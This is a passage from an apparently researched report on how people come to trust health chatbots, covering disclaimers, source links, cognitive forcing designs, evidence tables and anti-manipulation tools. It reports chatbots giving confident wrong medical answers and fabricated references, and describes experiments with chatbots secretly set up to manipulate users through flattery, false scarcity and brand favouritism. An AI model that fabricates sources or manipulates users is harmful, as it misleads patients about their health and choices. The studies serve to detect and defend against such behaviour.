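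One tentative reply described a person's headache and disturbed vision as "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers classed it as inaccurate, but 36% of participants thought it was accurate, the highest share for any of the five inaccurate replies. A patient could easily read that "probably" as reassurance. The study is only suggestive, though, because no clinician checked the classifications and the replies differed in content as well as tone.

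### Links to sources

Links let people check an answer, though they don't show how likely it is to be wrong. Many people don't use them. In Kim's experiment, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the replies, but said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for around two thirds of them. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it matched the AI's answer. Yazan and colleagues criticise this kind of self-report as noisy.

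Researchers have tested verbal doubt, percentages, scored arguments and highlighted words at least once each with lay people and medical questions. The main experiment on links, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, used objective questions that were not specifically about health. According to the summary of that experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, links and contradictions within an explanation both made participants rely less on wrong answers, while explanations in general made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

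The result may not carry over to health if the sources don't exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Readers who click on a dead link may become suspicious, as some of Villavicencio's participants did, but those who read only the titles will find an invented reference as reassuring as a real one.

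### How much caution chatbots express

A 2026 audit in *BMJ Open* found that five chatbots expressed very little doubt when answering questions on subjects where misinformation is common. Each chatbot answered 50 questions. Two experts in each field rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, meaning a lay person who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. About 30% of all answers were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic.

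BMJ Group reports that the answers were consistently confident, with few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Half the answers were problematic and nearly all sounded confident, so a reader could not tell from the tone which ones were reliable.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation and acknowledge that this may have inflated the 49.6% rate, so it doesn't estimate how often people get bad advice. Open-ended questions, such as requests for a list, produced 40 of the highly problematic answers. Companies have also replaced the models, which dated from February 2025. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a test of newer chatbots on a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight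 of 44 answers. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none of the 44 answers was potentially harmful. The questions in this test were much less provocative, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether chatbots have improved.

Audits of disclaimers seem to contradict each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 LLMs on 500 common patient questions, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one model released in 2022 and 0.97% from the four released in 2025. Yet *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models in July 2025 indicated that the user should consult a medical professional.

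The main reason is that the two teams counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, for example that it is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice. They excluded advice to see a doctor, which Reis and colleagues included. The questions differed too. Reis and colleagues chose messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a doctor, so a referral was the natural reply. Sharma's questions also covered drug interactions and lab results. Chatbots therefore seem to have largely stopped saying "I am not a doctor" while still telling people to see one.

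Neither disclaimers nor referrals are a good guide to whether an answer is wrong. The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where an error can be just as dangerous. Its referrals did become more urgent when the symptoms were more serious. This helps patients judge how serious the problem may be, but not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

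Disclaimers are also scarce in answers about medical images, where patients may need them most. Few patients can check a chatbot's reading of a scan, though they can compare written advice with a health website. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an audit of ten models on low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. Several leading models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave no disclaimers in their answers about images.

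### Whether readers act on warnings

A general disclaimer applies equally to right and wrong answers, so *w* equals *c* in the formula above. The disclaimer can therefore improve calibrated trust only if it prompts people to check the answers. There is little evidence that short disclaimers do this. The small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment hardly changed trust.

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% for replies without one. The 89% was for a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". Most participants had recognised that advice as wrong, so they were probably reacting to it rather than to the disclaimer. The researchers did not test the same reply with and without a disclaimer, so they could not isolate the disclaimer's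 effect.

Longer warnings lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 US adults read the same five health conversations with GPT-5.2. For 116 of them, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, each with an example of a bad health answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some versions included extra cards on how LLMs work.

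The cards reduced average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI in general, while explaining how LLMs work made no significant difference. People who knew less about AI started out more trusting, and their trust fell further. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

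Zhou and colleagues also hoped the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 with the one-line warning and 3.85 with the cards, which was not a significant difference. However, confidence is not the same as skill, and someone who has just learned that chatbots make mistakes she could not spot may be right to feel less sure.

The experiment did not ask participants to accept or reject a mix of right and wrong answers, so the fall in trust could mean less over-reliance, more under-reliance or both. Every participant saw at least the one-line warning, so the results don't show whether that line has any effect. Participants also had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which few people would put up with before asking ChatGPT a health question.

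Denecke and Gabarron suggest tying warnings to the user's symptom and including something the user can do. One of their chest-pain replies told the user to call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room, and added that its advice did not replace medical care. Nobody has yet compared such a warning with a generic one in patients with the same symptom.

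## Interfaces that make users think before they accept an answer

Disclaimers and statements of uncertainty help only if readers respond to them, and many don't. Some researchers have therefore changed when or how an AI gives its answer, so that people have to think for themselves first. Others warn people about manipulation during a conversation or train them beforehand. Most of the experiments used everyday tasks, such as judging house prices or choosing a hotel, and the few that involved medical decisions had some of the least encouraging results.

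### Committing or waiting before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment as someone makes a decision. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation separately, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and act on that. If so, an explanation can raise trust without helping anyone spot a mistake.

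Their 199 US online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They chose on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
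- They waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But people without any AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals, probably because it made people reject some good suggestions too. A rough estimate from the published averages is that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67%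 with forcing. If this estimate is correct, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a much more reliable AI.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give to LLMs in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions the fatigue physicians develop when they get too many alerts.

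Suppose a woman with a new headache asks a health chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor. With the first forcing design, she would describe her symptoms and choose from a list of options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, before the chatbot showed its own choice. If she chose self-care and the chatbot recommended emergency care because the pain had started suddenly, the disagreement would give her a specific point to consider. With the second design, she would wait half a minute for the answer and perhaps form her own opinion in the meantime.

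Both designs work best if she already has a useful opinion. Many people know that rice contains more carbohydrates than broccoli, but few know that a headache is more dangerous when it starts suddenly. People in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, so committing to an answer first could make her hold on to one that was too mild. If she forgot to mention that the pain was sudden, the chatbot might also recommend rest, and she would be reassured that it agreed with her.

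### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that forcing designs still revolve around the machine's recommendation, because they explain only the option it prefers. He proposes that an AI should instead present evidence for and against each option a person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. The woman with the headache might see something like this:

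| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an emergency department now | The pain started suddenly, and her neck is stiff | Most headaches are harmless |
| Rest at home and see how it develops | Most headaches pass without treatment | A sudden start and a stiff neck can mean bleeding around the brain |

The table shows her which symptoms matter, while the forcing designs show this only once they reveal the answer. But the table's tidy layout also makes the two options look about equally reasonable, even though one of them could kill her.

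Showing how strong each piece of evidence is could correct that impression. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, it is

log [P(*x* | *h*) ÷ P(*x* | not *h*)],

the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the option is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it.

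Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of headaches with a dangerous cause start suddenly, compared with 10% of other headaches. A sudden start then multiplies the odds of a dangerous cause by eight, which raises a chance of one in 100 to about one in 13. A display that showed only the large weight could make the woman think a dangerous cause was likely, when it is still fairly unlikely. Yet one in 13 is more than enough reason to go to hospital. Evidence about what is wrong with her therefore isn't enough to decide what she should do, and a health chatbot would have to help with both.

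Le and colleagues tested the approach in two online experiments in which lay people judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and others saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories. People in the last group made better decisions than those who saw the prediction and were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to disagree with it when it was right.

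*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The group that tested Miller's idea could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. They made little use of the buttons, and their estimates were not significantly better. Le's participants had seen some evidence without asking for it, which may explain part of the difference. If people with money at stake hardly look at optional evidence, a chatbot should probably not hide a warning sign behind a button.

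*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a tool that shows the evidence in an image for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports comments from physicians choosing treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The comments suggest that interfaces offering several options took more mental effort and drew attention away from the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of those seven had seen a single recommended treatment. Seven comments are weak evidence, but they count against Miller's proposal. Busy users may also prefer a recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) warns.

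### Questions in place of advice

An AI can also turn its assessment into a question. Danry and colleagues tested an AI that does this, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that questions made people better at judging claims than explanations or no feedback did. Such an AI might ask the woman with the headache whether pain that started so suddenly is likely to be ordinary tension. She would have to draw the conclusion herself, but the question would point her to the important symptom.

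Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (*Trust by Design*, 2026) built the chatbot CASELy to help university students reflect on their emotions and decisions. A student writes about a realistic situation at university and receives an automated analysis, which includes suggested exercises. In the conversation that follows, the chatbot gives no advice or interpretations. It asks one open question at a time, based only on what the student has written, and ends with a summary in the student's own words.

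Four students took part in the pilot, three with the conversation and one without. Those who had the conversation rated their experience higher, but this means very little with only one student in the comparison group. The interviews are more informative. One student appreciated being told "your decision, I respect that". Another said that, although it was a bot, "you're talking with someone real". Hassan and colleagues interpret this comment as a sign of appropriate trust, but it could equally mean that the chatbot seemed too human. They did not measure whether any student relied on the chatbot too much or too little.

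A chatbot like CASELy would serve the woman with the headache badly. It might ask what worries her most about the pain, or what she would tell a friend in her position. These are good questions for a student deciding whether to change courses, because the student knows more about the decision than the software does. But the woman doesn't know that a sudden start is important, and a chatbot that works only from her words could not bring it up.

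A plain factual question, such as the one GPT-4o failed to ask in the Oxford trial, would help her much more. She could say in a few seconds, without careful reasoning, whether the pain came on suddenly or built up over hours. Her reply would improve the chatbot's answer, whereas the questions from Danry and CASELy are meant to improve the user's thinking.

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

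The DISARM interface, from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, labels manipulative messages as the user reads them. It covers 17 tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, and groups them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a notice, which they cannot skip, that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then see a small tag under each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure it uses. Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with an explanation and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covers the whole conversation.

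In the main experiment, 488 US adults asked for advice from a chatbot secretly set up to steer them toward a harmful belief, for example about managing money. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward that belief, and those with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. People's intention to act on at least some of the advice was also lower with DISARM, at 3.2 rather than 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Both measures were self-reported, and the experiment did not observe any decisions, so it is unknown whether DISARM would change what people do.

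The result also depended on DISARM having access to the plan of tactics that the chatbot generated before each reply. The developer of a companion app that makes users feel guilty is unlikely to provide such plans. When the researchers had an LLM label the tactics from the text alone, its labels agreed with human ones little more often than chance would predict. Even the two human labellers agreed with each other only moderately.

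Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how false alarms would affect people getting honest advice. This matters in health, where a truthful warning can sound like pressure. If an interface tagged "you could lose your sight if you stop these drops" as emotional pressure, a patient might discount advice she needed.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar idea with a detector that actually analysed the text. An animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when it detected one of five dark patterns, including flattery and favouritism toward a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used these patterns at set points. People went along with 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions without the dog, and 53.7% when the dog showed a warning they could dismiss. The share who chose a more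 expensive, lower-rated hotel over the alternative fell from 50% to 13%.

These were choices rather than opinions, although nobody booked a room. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 replies that were meant to contain no dark pattern. Its detection task was easier than DISARM's would be, because the researchers had defined five fairly blatant patterns in advance.

One version of the dog used cognitive forcing by making people type a reply to each warning before they could continue. They went along with 63.0% of the manipulative suggestions, which was not significantly different from the group without a dog or the group that could dismiss the warning. Any text counted as a reply, so people could get past the warning by typing a word or two. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to think requiring a reply works better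 than a warning people can dismiss.

### Training people before the conversation

Training prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it, so it doesn't require a detector. In LLMimic, an online exercise that takes about 15 minutes, people act as an LLM in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and pick the better of two replies, while a score shows how well they are learning. Some examples show how an LLM learns to persuade, for instance by appealing to emotions.

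*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the exercise with 274 US adults. A control group watched a video about the history of AI instead. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular reason, or promoted certain hotels. People who had done the exercise had 0.58 times the control group's odds of being persuaded (p = 0.045). If a chatbot persuaded half of an untrained group, for example, it would persuade about 37% of a trained one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 49%.

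The exercise seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the request for a genuine charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a drawback. A parent with this training might also resist a chatbot's sound arguments for a vaccine. Participants knew no real money was involved, and none of the three situations concerned health.

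Inoculation is a more targeted kind of training in which people practise refuting a weak version of a false argument so that they can resist a stronger one later. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained people with a chatbot that pretended to hold common misconceptions, then helped the user find arguments against them. The topics were exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature.

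The analysis covered 61 people, each of whom went through all four topics, one with the chatbot and the others with different preparation. For each topic, they used a 15-point scale to rate how certain they were of a true statement, then read a persuasive essay against it and rated their certainty again.

| Preparation | Average fall in certainty after the essay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Reading an essay that supported the truth | 1.80 |
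| Writing refutations of four misconceptions | 1.62 |
| Talking to the chatbot | 0.50 |

The statistical evidence for the chatbot is weaker than its large apparent advantage over the other methods suggests. A direct comparison between the chatbot and no preparation was significant, but the test across all four conditions was not (p = 0.09). An analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics was also not significant, and it reduced the chatbot's advantage over no preparation to about a third of a point. The essay also came immediately after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether any protection would last until someone came across the false claim in real life.

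Each lesson covered only one subject. A person can't practise refuting every false claim about health, so this method suits predictable ones, such as common myths about a vaccine that a clinic is about to offer. Learning to recognise tactics could help with more subjects, but recognition may not be enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 people in total. The training helped people identify the manipulation but improved their judgment of what was true only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

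### Friction, effort and emergencies

People may not want an interface that makes them think harder. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, though the average differences were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 when the suggestion appeared immediately and 3.62 with forcing, and the difference was not significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex. Paid participants also have to finish the task with whatever interface they get, whereas a patient who is tired of answering questions can open a different chatbot.

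Forcing could also widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But a completely correct answer meant both finding the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved significantly at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 points respectively. So people who dislike hard thinking caught the AI's mistakes almost as often, but seem to have had more trouble working out what to do instead. A health chatbot that encourages doubt should also make the next step easy for them, for instance by giving the number of a nurse helpline.

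In medicine, the most serious objection to these interfaces is that they delay the answer, and none of these experiments with lay people involved an emergency. A 30-second wait is short compared with the journey to a hospital. The greater danger is that someone in severe pain closes the app before reaching the answer, or takes a calm series of questions as a sign that there is no hurry. When symptoms suggest an emergency, a chatbot should therefore give its advice immediately, without these exercises. Asking users to commit to their own answer first and showing them lists of evidence are better suited to less urgent decisions, such as whether to start taking a supplement.

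The chatbot can make this exception only if it recognises the emergency. So for the woman with the headache, the best design probably starts with two or three quick questions about warning signs. If she says the pain came on suddenly, the chatbot should tell her to get emergency care before it shows her anything else.
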